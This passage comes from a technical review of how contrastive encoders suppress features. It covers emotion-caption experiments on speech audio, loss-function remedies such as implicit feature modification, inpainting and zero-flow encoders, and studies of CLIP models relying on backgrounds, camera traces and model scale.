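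| Dataset | Clips per caption | Collision rate | Mean maximum similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 19.90 | 0.556 | 0.971 |
| Mined clips | 1.16 | 0.038 | 0.827 |
| AudioCaps, general sound clips | 1.09 | 0.003 | 0.804 |
| Spoken words | 5.53 | 0.006 | 0.759 |

In the first experiment, Tonmoy removed the emotion words from the captions, embedded the remaining text, and filled each batch with clips that had similar descriptions. The similarity of the closest negative rose from 0.83 to 0.89, and each batch contained 6.6 emotions on average, but nearly all captions were still different. Emotion accuracy was 0.222, compared with 0.231 for random batches, so grouping by scene didn't help.

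In the second, each clip received one of 16 captions that described only the emotion, such as "Speech with an angry tone, spoken by a person". The collision rate in a batch rose from 0.04 to 0.98. Emotion accuracy averaged 0.310 over three random seeds, compared with 0.221 for the original captions, and the two sets of results did not overlap. Keyword accuracy fell from 0.930 to 0.903.

Tonmoy concludes that collisions matter and similarity alone does not. But an exact collision can't directly train the encoder to represent emotion, because a negative caption identical to the positive one contributes nothing to the anchor's gradient. The encoder has to use emotion because the remaining negative captions differ from the positive one only in emotion. A high collision rate is a sign of this, since a dataset with few distinct captions leaves the encoder few details to use.

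The failure of scene grouping doesn't rule out similarity either. In CREMA-D, 55.6% of captions have an exact duplicate, so their maximum similarity is 1. The overall mean is 0.971, so the remaining captions must have a mean maximum similarity of about 0.93. Scene grouping reached only 0.89, and the grouped captions could still differ in details of the scene. Neither measurement counts the negatives that match the anchor in everything except emotion, which would be a more direct measure.

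The new captions also turn training into emotion classification. Let n_c be the number of times caption c occurs among the positive and the negatives together, s_c the clip's similarity to that caption, and y the clip's own caption. InfoNCE then becomes

$$L = \log n_y - \log\frac{n_y\,e^{s_y/\tau}}{\sum_{c} n_c\,e^{s_c/\tau}}$$

The first term doesn't depend on the encoder. The second is the usual loss for a 16-class classifier, weighted by how often each caption occurs. Tonmoy accepts that the relabelling is a supervised signal, but replies that the original captions contained the same emotion words and had no effect.

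The relabelling result supports the proposed explanation but doesn't isolate it. Relabelling removes the scene descriptions, but it also gives every emotion a standard wording, which may be closer to the class names in the test. A useful control would add the standard emotion phrase to each original caption. If emotion accuracy stayed near 0.22, the wording could not explain the gain. A linear readout would also help, because the zero-shot score can be low when the embedding contains information about emotion that isn't aligned with the class names.

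The effect was much smaller on IEMOCAP, whose recordings are improvised and don't follow fixed sentences. Accuracy was 0.223 with the emotion captions and 0.204 with the original ones. Even on RAVDESS, relabelling raised accuracy by 0.089, less than a third of the 0.297 gained with CREMA-D. Cleaner recordings and closer resemblance to the test may account for the rest of that gain.

All of these results come from one base model in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Scores for the same starting model vary between the preprint's tables, from 0.211 to 0.216 for emotion and from 0.894 to 0.915 for keywords. The change of −0.0007 is therefore not a detectable effect. The gain from relabelling is large by comparison and appeared in every run, which makes it the most reliable result in the study.

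### Designing a dataset that makes an attribute necessary

Making an attribute necessary takes negatives that match the anchor in every other feature the encoder can use. Suppose there are k such negatives and the wanted attribute has V equally common values. At a low temperature, using the average number of collisions, learning the attribute lowers InfoNCE by about

$$\Delta = \log\frac{1+k}{1+k/V}$$

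For six emotions, the incentive is 0 when k = 0, 0.54 when k = 1, 1.4 when k = 10 and 1.75 when k = 127. It cannot exceed log 6, or 1.79. About ten well-matched negatives therefore provide most of the possible incentive, so matching the whole batch is unnecessary.

This calculation and the experiments suggest the following procedure, which none of these studies tested as a whole:

1. Check that the attribute helps match the positives. A caption has to mention or imply it, and augmentation has to leave it recognisable in at least some pairs.
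2. Find out what else could match them. Remove the attribute from the captions, or hide it in the images, and measure how often a trained encoder still finds the right partner. If it nearly always does, the attribute isn't necessary.
3. Create groups in which those other features stay the same and the attribute varies, for example by recording the same sentences in several emotions. If new recordings aren't possible, remove competing details from the captions or disturb them in some of the views.
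4. Give each anchor about ten negatives from its own group that can differ in the attribute. Exclude negatives with exactly the same caption, since they are false negatives and cannot teach the difference.
5. Train a control on random batches of the same data for the same number of steps, using several seeds for both. Test the wanted attribute on data from a different source, and test the other attributes that users may need.

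The fourth step matters most when a small controlled dataset is mixed with a large ordinary one. Tonmoy predicts that mixing them would weaken the effect but did not test this. If CREMA-D's 7,442 clips were mixed with the 888,800 others, a random batch of 128 would contain about one of them. Nearly every negative would then differ from a CREMA-D clip in its subject or setting, and the encoder could again match the clip without recognising emotion. Drawing the controlled clips in separate batches would avoid this, provided any stored negatives also came from the controlled data.

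For the last step, the dataset should record where each example came from. Tonmoy found 44 of 200 test clips from the speech collection Common Voice in the training set and had to rerun the data collection to identify them. The study therefore reports no retrieval results on Common Voice.

Making one attribute necessary usually lowers accuracy on others. In the CREMA-D runs, emotion accuracy rose about six points for each point of keyword accuracy lost in the first 150 steps, but only about two points for each point lost in the next 250. Stopping early, or alternating the controlled batches with ordinary ones, may limit the loss. When users need both features, another option is to hide the competing feature only some of the time, as in the experiments of Tamkin and colleagues.

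## Experiments that change the loss function

Hiding a competing feature, or holding it constant across negatives, requires knowing which feature it is. Researchers have therefore also tried keeping the images and pairs the same and changing the loss so that one feature alone no longer satisfies it. Such a method adds a feature if a neglected feature becomes easier to read out while the dominant one stays about as easy to read out as before. If the dominant feature becomes harder to read out, the method has traded one feature for the other, as lower temperatures did in the Trifeature sweeps. Distinguishing these outcomes requires separate readouts of both features, which several studies don't report.

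### Implicit feature modification

Robinson and colleagues start from an imagined adversary that can move each embedding by a distance of up to ε to make the comparison as hard as possible. For an anchor embedding v of length 1, the loss rises fastest when a negative moves in the direction of v and the positive moves in the opposite direction. These directions stay the same however far the embeddings move, so the adversary's best choice is a straight step:

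$$v_p \to v_p - \varepsilon v, \qquad v_i \to v_i + \varepsilon v$$

Since v · v = 1, the step lowers the positive's similarity to the anchor by ε and raises each negative's by ε. It therefore subtracts ε/τ from the positive's logit (the exponent in InfoNCE) and adds ε/τ to each negative's. The modified loss is

$$L_\varepsilon = -\log\frac{e^{(s_p-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s_p-\varepsilon)/\tau}+\sum_i e^{(s_i+\varepsilon)/\tau}} = \log\left(1 + e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}\sum_i e^{(s_i-s_p)/\tau}\right)$$

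Training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one, which takes two extra lines of code. The step is meant to remove whatever the encoder currently uses to recognise the positive, so that the encoder has to find something else. To illustrate the step, Robinson and colleagues looked up the photographs whose embeddings were closest to the shifted ones. For a positive showing a car, ε = 0.1 led to a different car of similar colour and pose, while ε = 1 changed the colour, pose and type of vehicle.

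The right-hand form of the loss suggests a more modest effect, because it is ordinary InfoNCE with every negative counted e^(2ε/τ) times. The negatives keep their relative weights, so only the length of each anchor's gradient changes, not its direction. The increase is mainly for anchors that the encoder already matches easily. Lowering the temperature instead shifts weight towards the hardest negatives, and this difference may explain why implicit feature modification does less harm to colour.

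It also limits what the method can do. Suppose an encoder reads a 15-bit code and has 1,023 negatives at τ = 0.05. Only negatives that share the anchor's code still strengthen other features. Most sets of 1,023 negatives contain none, so the method raises their average weight from about 0.015 to at most 0.03. This is consistent with the method's failure to help VSE++ when every image-caption pair carried a unique number.

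On Trifeature, Robinson and colleagues trained with ε = 0.1 at temperatures of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5. Averaged over three runs, the readouts of colour, shape and texture all improved at every temperature, which is consistent with added features. However, the formula doesn't explain the gain at 0.5. At that temperature, the modification lengthens any anchor's gradient by less than 2% with a batch of 512, the size used in their temperature sweeps, whatever the encoder has learned.

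The gains on ordinary photographs were small. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, MoCo-v2 reached 80.4% accuracy. Adding the modification gave 81.1% at ε = 0.05, 80.9% at 0.1 and 80.7% at 0.2, averaged over five runs. On other object datasets, the modified loss alone averaged 76.0% and the ordinary loss 75.9%, while a mixture of the two did better than either. Object accuracy can't establish Robinson and colleagues' inference that the two losses teach complementary features.

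They also tested lung scans from patients in a study of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. With ε = 0.1, a linear readout explained more of the variance in measures of how much air a patient can breathe out in one second (0.615, up from 0.566) and in total (0.691, up from 0.661). Most of the accuracy scores for emphysema and breathlessness hardly changed or fell. According to the text, ε = 0.5 and ε = 1 improved every outcome, but in the results table, accuracy on one type of emphysema fell from 55.7% to 54.9% at ε = 0.5, and accuracy to within one grade on breathlessness fell from 72.5% to 71.9% at ε = 1.

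### Predicting the missing part of an image

A reconstruction loss resists feature suppression because an easy feature doesn't help the network reconstruct the rest of the image. The variational autoencoder was less vulnerable to added random bits for the same reason. If the encoder leaves out a digit laid over a photograph, the predicted pixels there stay wrong no matter how well the background identifies the image.

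Li and colleagues use inpainting, in which a second network, the decoder, fills in patches hidden from the encoder. If M(x) is the masked image, E the encoder and D the decoder, the total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{contrastive}} + 10\,\lVert D(E(M(x))) - x\rVert$$

They first train on inpainting alone, then add the contrastive loss, and discard the decoder after training. Their contrastive part follows MoCo, so MoCo is the closest control. The table gives accuracy on digits on photographs and on FairFace, a dataset of faces, both with the encoder frozen and after fine-tuning it with labels.

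| Feature | MoCo, frozen | With inpainting, frozen | MoCo, fine-tuned | With inpainting, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 15.7% | 88.3% | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| Background object | 48.5% | 46.5% | 54.9% | 54.7% |
| Age | 44.5% | 50.0% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| Gender | 78.6% | 87.2% | 91.3% | 92.3% |
| Ethnicity | 61.9% | 61.2% | 69.2% | 69.0% |

Robinson and colleagues object that combining a contrastive loss with an autoencoder avoids suppressing some features at the expense of others. The background and ethnicity readouts did fall, but by only 2.0 and 0.7 points, while the digit readout rose by 72.6 points. This is close to adding a feature without harming the others. The fine-tuning results matter more for deciding when to use the method. When fine-tuned with enough labels, the MoCo encoder recovered the digit almost completely, so the method mainly helps people who keep the encoder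 frozen or have few labels.

The benefit also depends on the augmentations. On ImageNet, adding inpainting made almost no difference with the full set of augmentations (71.0%, against 71.1% for MoCo). With random cropping alone, which leaves colour available as a shortcut, adding inpainting raised accuracy from 59.0% to 64.1%. Inpainting without a contrastive loss reached only 43.7% with the full set.

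Reconstruction has its own bias toward large features, because its loss adds up error over pixels. A sign of disease 5 pixels across covers about 0.05% of an image 224 pixels wide, so an encoder can omit it with almost no increase in the loss. The encoder also has to use some of its capacity on large features that no later task needs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method retains irrelevant information.

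### Zero-flow encoders

*Zero-Flow Encoders* replaces the contrastive loss with a test of whether an embedding has left anything out. The test relies on a property of two independent draws, X and X′. If both come from the same distribution, swapping them keeps their midpoint the same and reverses the difference X′ − X, so the average difference at every midpoint is zero. The paper also proves the converse, that the distributions are identical if the average difference is zero at every midpoint.

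To apply this to two views of an image, the method compares the distribution of one view given the whole of the other with its distribution given only the other's embedding. These agree when the embedding f contains everything that one view reveals about the other. Let X and Y be the two views of one image, X′ and Y′ those of another, and X_t a point on the line between X and X′. A second network u learns to predict X′ − X, and the encoder learns to make that prediction vanish near the midpoint:

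$$L = \int_0^1 \omega(t)\,E\,\lVert u_t(X_t, f(Y), Y)\rVert^2\,dt + \int_0^1 E\,\lVert X' - X - u_t(X_t, f(Y'), Y)\rVert^2\,dt$$

The weight ω is largest at t = 0.5. A random watermark contains no information about the rest of a new photograph, so an embedding that contains only the watermark fails the test. In a finite training set, a unique watermark identifies its photograph, so such an embedding could pass, but only if the second network memorised the photographs.

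On CIFAR-10, the watermark quickly drove SimCLR's loss to zero. It was a random 10 × 10-pixel patch in the corner of each 32-pixel-wide photograph. The zero-flow loss was steady with and without the watermark. A steady loss could also mean that the encoder was learning little, so readout accuracy is better evidence. For larger datasets, the watermark covered a ninth of each image. The table lists readout accuracy first for encoders trained on clean images, then for those trained on watermarked images. A masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden patches and has no contrastive loss.

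| Data | SimCLR | Zero-flow | Masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 70.2% → 10.0% | 49.8% → 52.2% | 55.5% → 56.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 31.1% → 0.5% | 16.1% → 16.6% | 19.0% → 18.8% |
| ImageNet | 15.3% → 0.1% | 6.2% → 7.0% | 8.3% → 8.1% |

When the images carry watermarks, SimCLR falls to chance on all three datasets. Images reconstructed from the embeddings show that SimCLR and the zero-flow encoder both kept the watermark, which is the shortcut, but only the zero-flow encoder also kept the picture's content.

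On clean images, however, SimCLR beats the zero-flow encoder by a wide margin, with a 20-point lead on STL-10. The masked autoencoder also beats the zero-flow encoder in every row, although it uses a different type of network. SimCLR and the zero-flow encoder share a small network of three convolutional layers, which helps explain the low accuracies on ImageNet. So far, the results support zero-flow training only when there is a strong shortcut, and even then simple reconstruction works at least as well.

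### Fisher contrastive learning

Wu and colleagues treat each image in a batch as a class with two members, its two views. They compute one matrix, Σ_W, for the spread between the views of an image and another, Σ_B, for the spread between images. With a small constant λ and the identity matrix I, the loss is

$$L = -\log \operatorname{tr}\left[(\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Sigma_B\right]$$

If each feature has its own direction in the embedding, the trace is a sum with one term per feature. Each term is the spread between images divided by the sum of λ and the spread between views. Adding shape to the embedding can therefore increase the trace even when colour alone distinguishes every image, whereas it would barely lower the InfoNCE loss.

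The sum alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the embeddings have length 1 and augmentation changes neither colour nor shape. The total spread between images can't exceed 1, and an encoder that puts all of it into a single direction representing colour gets the same score as an encoder that divides it between colour and shape. Wu and colleagues' theorem on recovering features excludes such cases by requiring the outputs to be uncorrelated, each with variance 1, but the loss doesn't include this requirement.

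Even with it, a feature can take up several outputs. A colour feature with ten values has nine uncorrelated functions, and each has the same value in both views. If augmentation disturbs shape slightly, these nine functions would take precedence over shape.

In the paper's simulation, each example has 18 coordinates. Two form a C-shaped curve for each of two classes, and the other 16 are random. After training, a classifier that copies the majority label of the five nearest embeddings was 85.3% accurate with the new loss and 58.0% accurate with SimCLR, in one reported run. The formulas that generate the data imply that the sign of the first coordinate alone predicts the class with about 91% accuracy. Both encoders therefore lost class information that was easy to read from the input, though SimCLR lost much more.

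In the medical test, Wu and colleagues trained encoders on a public collection of 10,298 images of white blood cells, fine-tuned them to detect acute promyelocytic leukaemia using cells from 82 patients, and tested them on 24 others, half of whom had the disease. Fisher contrastive learning classified 18 of the 24 correctly, compared with 17 for VICReg and 16 for SimCLR. The paper reports no confidence intervals, and a difference of one or two patients could easily be chance. The experiment also doesn't identify a feature that SimCLR suppressed, so even a reliable gain wouldn't show that the new loss had restored one.

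### Probabilistic embeddings

The fault that Wei and Yuan address is the loss of faint medical signs that augmentation obscures. Their encoder gives each view a mean and a variance for every dimension of the embedding. If the means of the two views differ by Δ_j in dimension j, and their variances there are a_j and b_j, the central part of the loss is equal to

$$\frac14\sum_j\left[\Delta_j^2\left(\frac{1}{a_j}+\frac{1}{b_j}\right)+\frac{(a_j-b_j)^2}{a_j b_j}\right]$$

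A difference of 1 between two means adds 0.5 to the loss when both variances are 1, but only 0.125 when both are 4. The encoder can therefore keep a sign that is visible in only one view by giving a high variance to the dimension that encodes it. Another term keeps the variances from growing without limit. Unlike InfoNCE, the method uses no negatives.

Wei and Yuan compared it with an ordinary loss of the same family by fine-tuning the encoders to outline organs in BTCV, a set of abdominal scans. The Dice score measures how much the predicted and true outlines overlap, with 100 for a perfect match.

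| Augmentation | Ordinary | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation and masking | 81.07 | 83.02 |
| Also contrast, brightness and noise | 80.75 | 83.20 |
| Also stretching, shearing and shifting | 80.65 | 83.27 |

As the explanation predicts, the advantage grows from 1.95 to 2.62 points as augmentation becomes stronger, but the evidence is weak because BTCV has only six validation scans. The full method reached 84.89 on BTCV, against 84.46 for the best competing method, and led by 0.5 to 2 points on three other datasets. These scores don't isolate the effect of the probabilistic part because the full method also includes reconstruction and rotation prediction.

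None of these tests includes an easy feature that competes with a harder one, and nothing in the loss suggests that it would help in that case. An unwanted feature that stays constant across views, such as a scanner's characteristic noise, can have low variance, and the loss aligns low-variance features most strongly.

### Joint losses in practice

When class labels are available, researchers can combine a supervised loss with one that matches the two views of each image. Xue and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the combination keeps features that each loss would drop on its own. Chen, Fu and colleagues tested a version called Thanos in *Improving Transfer and Robustness in Supervised Contrastive Learning*. Its matching loss takes negatives from the anchor's own class, so the encoder has to use something other than the class to tell the images apart.

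Spreading out a class's embeddings doesn't by itself keep its subclasses apart. Under the supervised loss, the embeddings of all the dogs could trade places at random without changing the loss, so fluffy and smooth dogs might be thoroughly mixed. Thanos therefore also trains an autoencoder within each class and adds its output to the embedding. After training on broad classes, its accuracy on fine subclasses averaged 11.1 points higher than with the supervised loss across five tasks. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 4.7 points higher than that of earlier methods. Removing either the spreading term or the autoencoder reduced the improvement on subclasses.

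Deng and Yang (2025), in *Context-Enriched Contrastive Loss*, instead add two losses for the whole batch. One compares images of the anchor's class with images of other classes. The other compares the anchor's second view with everything else, including images of its own class. They tested the combination on BiasedMNIST, where the background colour of a training digit almost always matches its class. BiasCon and SoftCon are earlier contrastive methods for this problem. The table gives accuracy when colour no longer predicts the digit.

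| Correlation in training | Ordinary | BiasCon, colour labels | Joint, colour labels | SoftCon, no colour labels | Joint, no colour labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90.8% | 97.7% | 98.1% | 96.6% | 97.2% |
| 0.999 | 11.8% | 92.8% | 95.0% | 65.6% | 74.0% |
| 0.9997 | 10.0% | 67.5% | 90.4% | – | – |

The large gains appear only when exceptions to the shortcut are very rare. On ordinary photographs, the joint loss improved on supervised contrastive training by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, 1.0 on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 on ImageNet.

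The reason for the gains on BiasedMNIST is unclear. Two views of one digit share a background colour unless augmentation changes it, so matching them should reward the encoder for using colour. Deng and Yang's augmentations include colour distortion and greyscale, which would weaken that reward. Unlike InfoNCE's, the gradient of their second loss as written also stays strong after the encoder has solved a comparison, which could let the encoder learn further features. But their derivation of the gradient uses ordinary InfoNCE, so the paper leaves it unclear which version of the loss accounts for the results.

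### Added or traded features

Of these methods, the inpainting loss has the clearest evidence that it adds features. Its experiments measured the neglected and the dominant feature separately, and the gain for the digit was far too large to be noise. Implicit feature modification also improved every feature on Trifeature, but its formula explains only part of that result. The images rebuilt from zero-flow embeddings also suggest that the method adds features, though it greatly reduces accuracy on clean data. The published scores for Fisher contrastive learning, probabilistic embeddings and Deng and Yang's joint loss measure task performance, which could also improve if the encoder had exchanged one feature for another.

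The choice of baselines makes the newer methods hard to rank. Wu and colleagues cite implicit feature modification as a remedy for suppression, but their leukaemia comparison includes only general-purpose methods from 2020 to 2022. *Zero-Flow Encoders* compares its method with SimCLR and with reconstruction, but not with the two combined. That combination would be the strongest baseline, since SimCLR did best on clean images and reconstruction was robust to the watermarks.

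Of these methods, only implicit feature modification has been tested by a separate group in the evidence covered here. Bleeker and colleagues tested it with numbered image-caption pairs. The results for the three 2026 methods come from the papers that introduced them.

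## Spurious features in widely used encoders

Encoders such as CLIP learn from hundreds of millions or billions of images, and nobody deliberately added shortcuts to their training data. It helps to test three claims separately when checking whether these encoders have the same fault. The first is that an encoder represents an unwanted feature, which a linear readout can show. The second is that its predictions depend on that feature, which researchers can show by changing only that feature. The third is that the contrastive loss is the cause. Testing this requires a second encoder with the same network and training data but a different loss.

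In Nadir and colleagues' study of chest X-rays, the pretrained encoder clearly represented medical devices, but giving rare groups more weight when training the classifier about doubled its worst-group accuracy. Because reweighting left the encoder unchanged, much of the reliance on devices came from how the classifier was trained.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Models trained on ImageNet usually lose accuracy on photographs from other sources. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reported that zero-shot CLIP models reduced this drop by up to 75% across seven datasets of such photographs.

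In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) object that most of these test sets were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. CLIP learns from different data and may have weaknesses of its own. To look for them, Wang and colleagues collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site for sharing wildlife sightings, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and tested one CLIP model on the photographs. For each animal, they put photographs with the background on which the model did best in an easy group, and those with the background on which it did worst in a hard group. They kept only animals for which the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between the two backgrounds. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, contains 13,100 photographs of 45 animals.

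The selecting model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. The table shows average accuracy for several CLIP models. B, L and bigG are vision transformer sizes in increasing order, and the number after the slash is the width in pixels of the patches the network divides an image into.

| Network | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32, used to select the photographs | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
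| B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

All the CLIP models lost accuracy on the hard group. Supervised ImageNet models were more robust on this test, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that CLIP models do not always generalise better.

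That comparison partly reflects how Wang and colleagues chose the photographs. Selecting cases that one CLIP model gets wrong disadvantages similar models, just as the older test sets disadvantage ImageNet models. They chose this bias deliberately, to expose CLIP's weaknesses, but CounterAnimal therefore can't show which kind of training produces more robust models in general. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) used ImageNet-X, whose photographs carry labels for ten visual factors. CLIP models were more robust than other models on six of them, including texture and shape, and less robust on pose and partial view. The two kinds of model showed a similar trend on background.

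### Is the background responsible?

The easy and hard groups contain different photographs, which may also differ in pose, distance or lighting. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) therefore cut out each animal, placed it on plain grey and cropped the image around it. The gaps between the groups stayed at about 10 and 6 points for two strong CLIP models, so the background cannot be the main reason for them.

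The procedure used the correct class to choose among possible cut-outs, which could hide some errors. On Waterbirds, where the true outlines are known, this made little difference. Removing the background raised the worst-group accuracy of a CLIP L/14 model from 83.6% to 96.0% with the chosen cut-outs and to 96.7% with the true outlines. CLIP's predictions on Waterbirds therefore seem to depend on the background, although cropping also makes the bird larger, which may account for part of the gain.

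*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) examines which parts of an image CLIP uses. The method clusters the image's patches by their embeddings. It then blocks one cluster at a time while the network forms the image embedding, and records how much that embedding's similarity to a class name falls. This gives a map of the regions that support the prediction. If the map for a wrong answer overlaps mainly with the background, the error is classified as background-driven.

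A B/16 model misclassified 32.1% of photographs in the easy group of CounterAnimal and 46.6% in the hard group. Background-driven errors made up 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group. Agarwal and colleagues call these shares nearly identical and conclude that accuracy gaps are a poor measure of background reliance. As a share of all photographs, however, background-driven errors rise from 2.0% to 3.4%, and this increase accounts for about a tenth of the difference in accuracy between the groups.

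Backgrounds could contribute to more errors than the method counts. Suppose a model normally recognises a polar bear by combining its shape with the snow. On grass, the shape alone may not be enough, and the model may predict another kind of bear. The map for that wrong answer would highlight the bear, so the method would not count the error as background-driven, even though the missing snow caused it.

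The maps also show correct answers that depend on the background. In one photograph, CLIP recognised a water ouzel, a bird that lives along streams, from the surrounding water. Getting the right answer from the wrong cue is often called a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Accuracy on ordinary photographs can't reveal the effect.

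### Eighteen CLIP variants on edited images

Agarwal and colleagues built a second test, COVAR, in which they controlled the background. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. They then made versions in which they changed the object's size, viewpoint, position or orientation. The dataset has 396,000 images.

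CLIP B/16's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower with new backgrounds than on the original photographs. The drop varied by class, from almost nothing to more than 50 points. Background-driven errors made up 15.6% of all errors, compared with 9.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Some of the drop may be due to the editing model, which can change the object as well as its surroundings. Re-creating each object's usual background with the same model would have controlled for this.

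The table gives accuracy and the share of errors that were background-driven for six of the 18 variants.

| Network | Training data | Accuracy, new background | Share of errors | Accuracy, object resized | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L/14 | OpenAI | 56.5% | 17.1% | 28.3% | 30.1% |
| L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 35.5% |
| L/14 | DFN-2B | 59.1% | 15.7% | 31.1% | 29.6% |
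| L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% | 32.6% | 30.2% |
| bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 33.5% | 32.7% |
| B/32 | DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 50.7% |

Making objects smaller had the largest effect. The DataComp L/14 model made background-driven errors on about 6% of images with new backgrounds and on 20% when the object's size also changed. A small object gives the network less information about the object, so the background has more influence.

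Agarwal and colleagues conclude that carefully selected training data reduces reliance on the background, but their results support this only weakly. With new backgrounds, the four L/14 models differ by at most 1.4 points, even though two of them were trained on filtered data (DataComp and DFN). A model trained on filtered data also had the highest share for resized objects, 50.7%. Its large patches are a more likely cause of the high share than its training data, since a B/16 model trained on the same data had a share of 30.5%.

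The tests show that CLIP models rely on backgrounds for some predictions. But all 18 variants learned by contrasting images with text, so the tests cannot show how a different loss would have affected this reliance.

### Traces of the camera

A photograph also contains traces of the camera and of later processing, most of them invisible to people. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for these traces in 47 encoders, some trained on image-caption pairs, some on images with class labels and some on unlabelled images. The last group includes MoCo v3, which uses a contrastive loss, and the DINO models, which do not compare an anchor with negatives.

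A linear readout of the best image-caption encoders identified JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing with more than 80% accuracy. Chance accuracy was 17% for the six JPEG settings and 33% each for sharpening and resizing. To test for traces of the camera, Ramos and colleagues masked 95% of each Flickr photograph so that its content would give few clues. All the image-caption encoders still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%, compared with 11% by chance.

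They also checked whether an image's nearest neighbours in the embedding space came from the same type of camera (smartphone or conventional). If both types were equally common, the types would match by chance about 50% of the time.

| Encoder | Learned from | Ten nearest neighbours from the same camera type |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/14 | Captions | 70.0% |
| SigLIP B/16 | Captions | 59.0% |
| MoCo v3 | Unlabelled images, contrastive loss | 58.3% |
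| ConvNeXt-B | Class labels | 57.1% |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images, no negatives | 54.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | Class labels | 53.1% |

These images were unmasked, so people's habits may explain part of the pattern, for example if they photograph food with phones and birds with larger cameras. The PairCams dataset removes this explanation. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph as a query, each encoder had to find its pair among photographs of other things. All of them did worse when those other photographs came from the same type of camera as the query. One encoder dropped from near-perfect retrieval to below 85%. Image-caption encoders had the largest drops, but encoders trained without a contrastive loss were affected too.

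### Why encoders learn these traces

Ramos and colleagues found that encoders trained to match images with captions are more sensitive to traces of the camera and compression than encoders trained to match views of the same image. One might expect the opposite, because two crops of one photograph share these traces, which makes them invariants in the ordinary sense when an encoder learns to match views. Captions seldom mention the camera, so a trace can help match an image to its caption only if it is correlated with the subject, as when sports photographers use long lenses.

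Augmentation is a likely reason why encoders differ in how much they encode about image processing and cameras. Methods such as DINOv2 blur images, change their colours and convert some to greyscale, while CLIP training normally changes them little. Ramos and colleagues trained a B/32 CLIP model on 15 million pairs with and without DINOv2's colour augmentations. The augmentations made image processing much harder to predict from the model's representations, and had a smaller, less consistent effect on predicting camera properties. Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP, which is trained without heavy augmentation, encodes less JPEG information than some other image-caption models. Ramos and colleagues say they can't definitively identify the source.

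*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether correlations in the training data lead encoders to represent spurious features. In the first experiments, which used supervised ImageNet training, the researchers assigned each class one of 22 JPEG settings, applied it to a chosen percentage of the class's images, and gave the rest random settings. At 0%, a linear readout could barely distinguish the settings. As the percentage rose, the encoder represented the settings more clearly and its object predictions depended on them more. It also became more sensitive to resizing and camera properties, which the researchers had not changed.

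The image-caption experiments used photographs from Re-LAION-2B, a web collection, that still carried camera data. The captions were sorted into 6,238 topics, and three sets of 6.4 million images were selected. The sets differed in how strongly topic was associated with camera make, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity. Measured from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the values were 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. Three kinds of network trained with the CLIP loss relied more on camera type in retrieval when the association was strongest. They usually relied on it less when the association was weakest, though the results from linear readouts were less clear.

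The loss stayed the same within each of these experiments, so the differences in results came from the data. The fault also appeared under supervised training, so a contrastive loss isn't necessary to produce it. No one has yet tested whether a contrastive loss makes it worse on the same data.

### Model size and training data

Developers usually improve an encoder by making it larger or training it on more data. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tests whether this also reduces reliance on spurious features, using zero-shot evaluations of 194 public image-text models. The models range from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and cover 24 training datasets.

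On CelebA, the models had to recognise blond hair, and gender was the spurious attribute. UrbanCars has two spurious attributes, the background and a second object. Its images show city cars and country cars pasted onto urban or rural scenes, each beside an object such as a traffic light or a cow. The table gives rank correlations across the models.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
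|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models are often also trained on more data and have newer designs, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in network size. They compared all 26 pairs of sizes within 11 series of such models. On average, the larger model scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but 0.6 points lower on the worst group of CelebA and 4.2 points lower on the worst group of UrbanCars.

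The UrbanCars results vary a lot around their average. In one series trained on LAION-2B, worst-group accuracy went from 72.8% to 48.8%, then 70.0%, then 78.4% as the network grew. The largest model scored higher than the smallest in four series, lower in six and the same in one. Five of the six series with lower scores are SigLIP and SigLIP2 models trained on the same Google dataset, WebLI. The results therefore show that a larger network doesn't reliably help, but they are weak evidence that size itself does harm.

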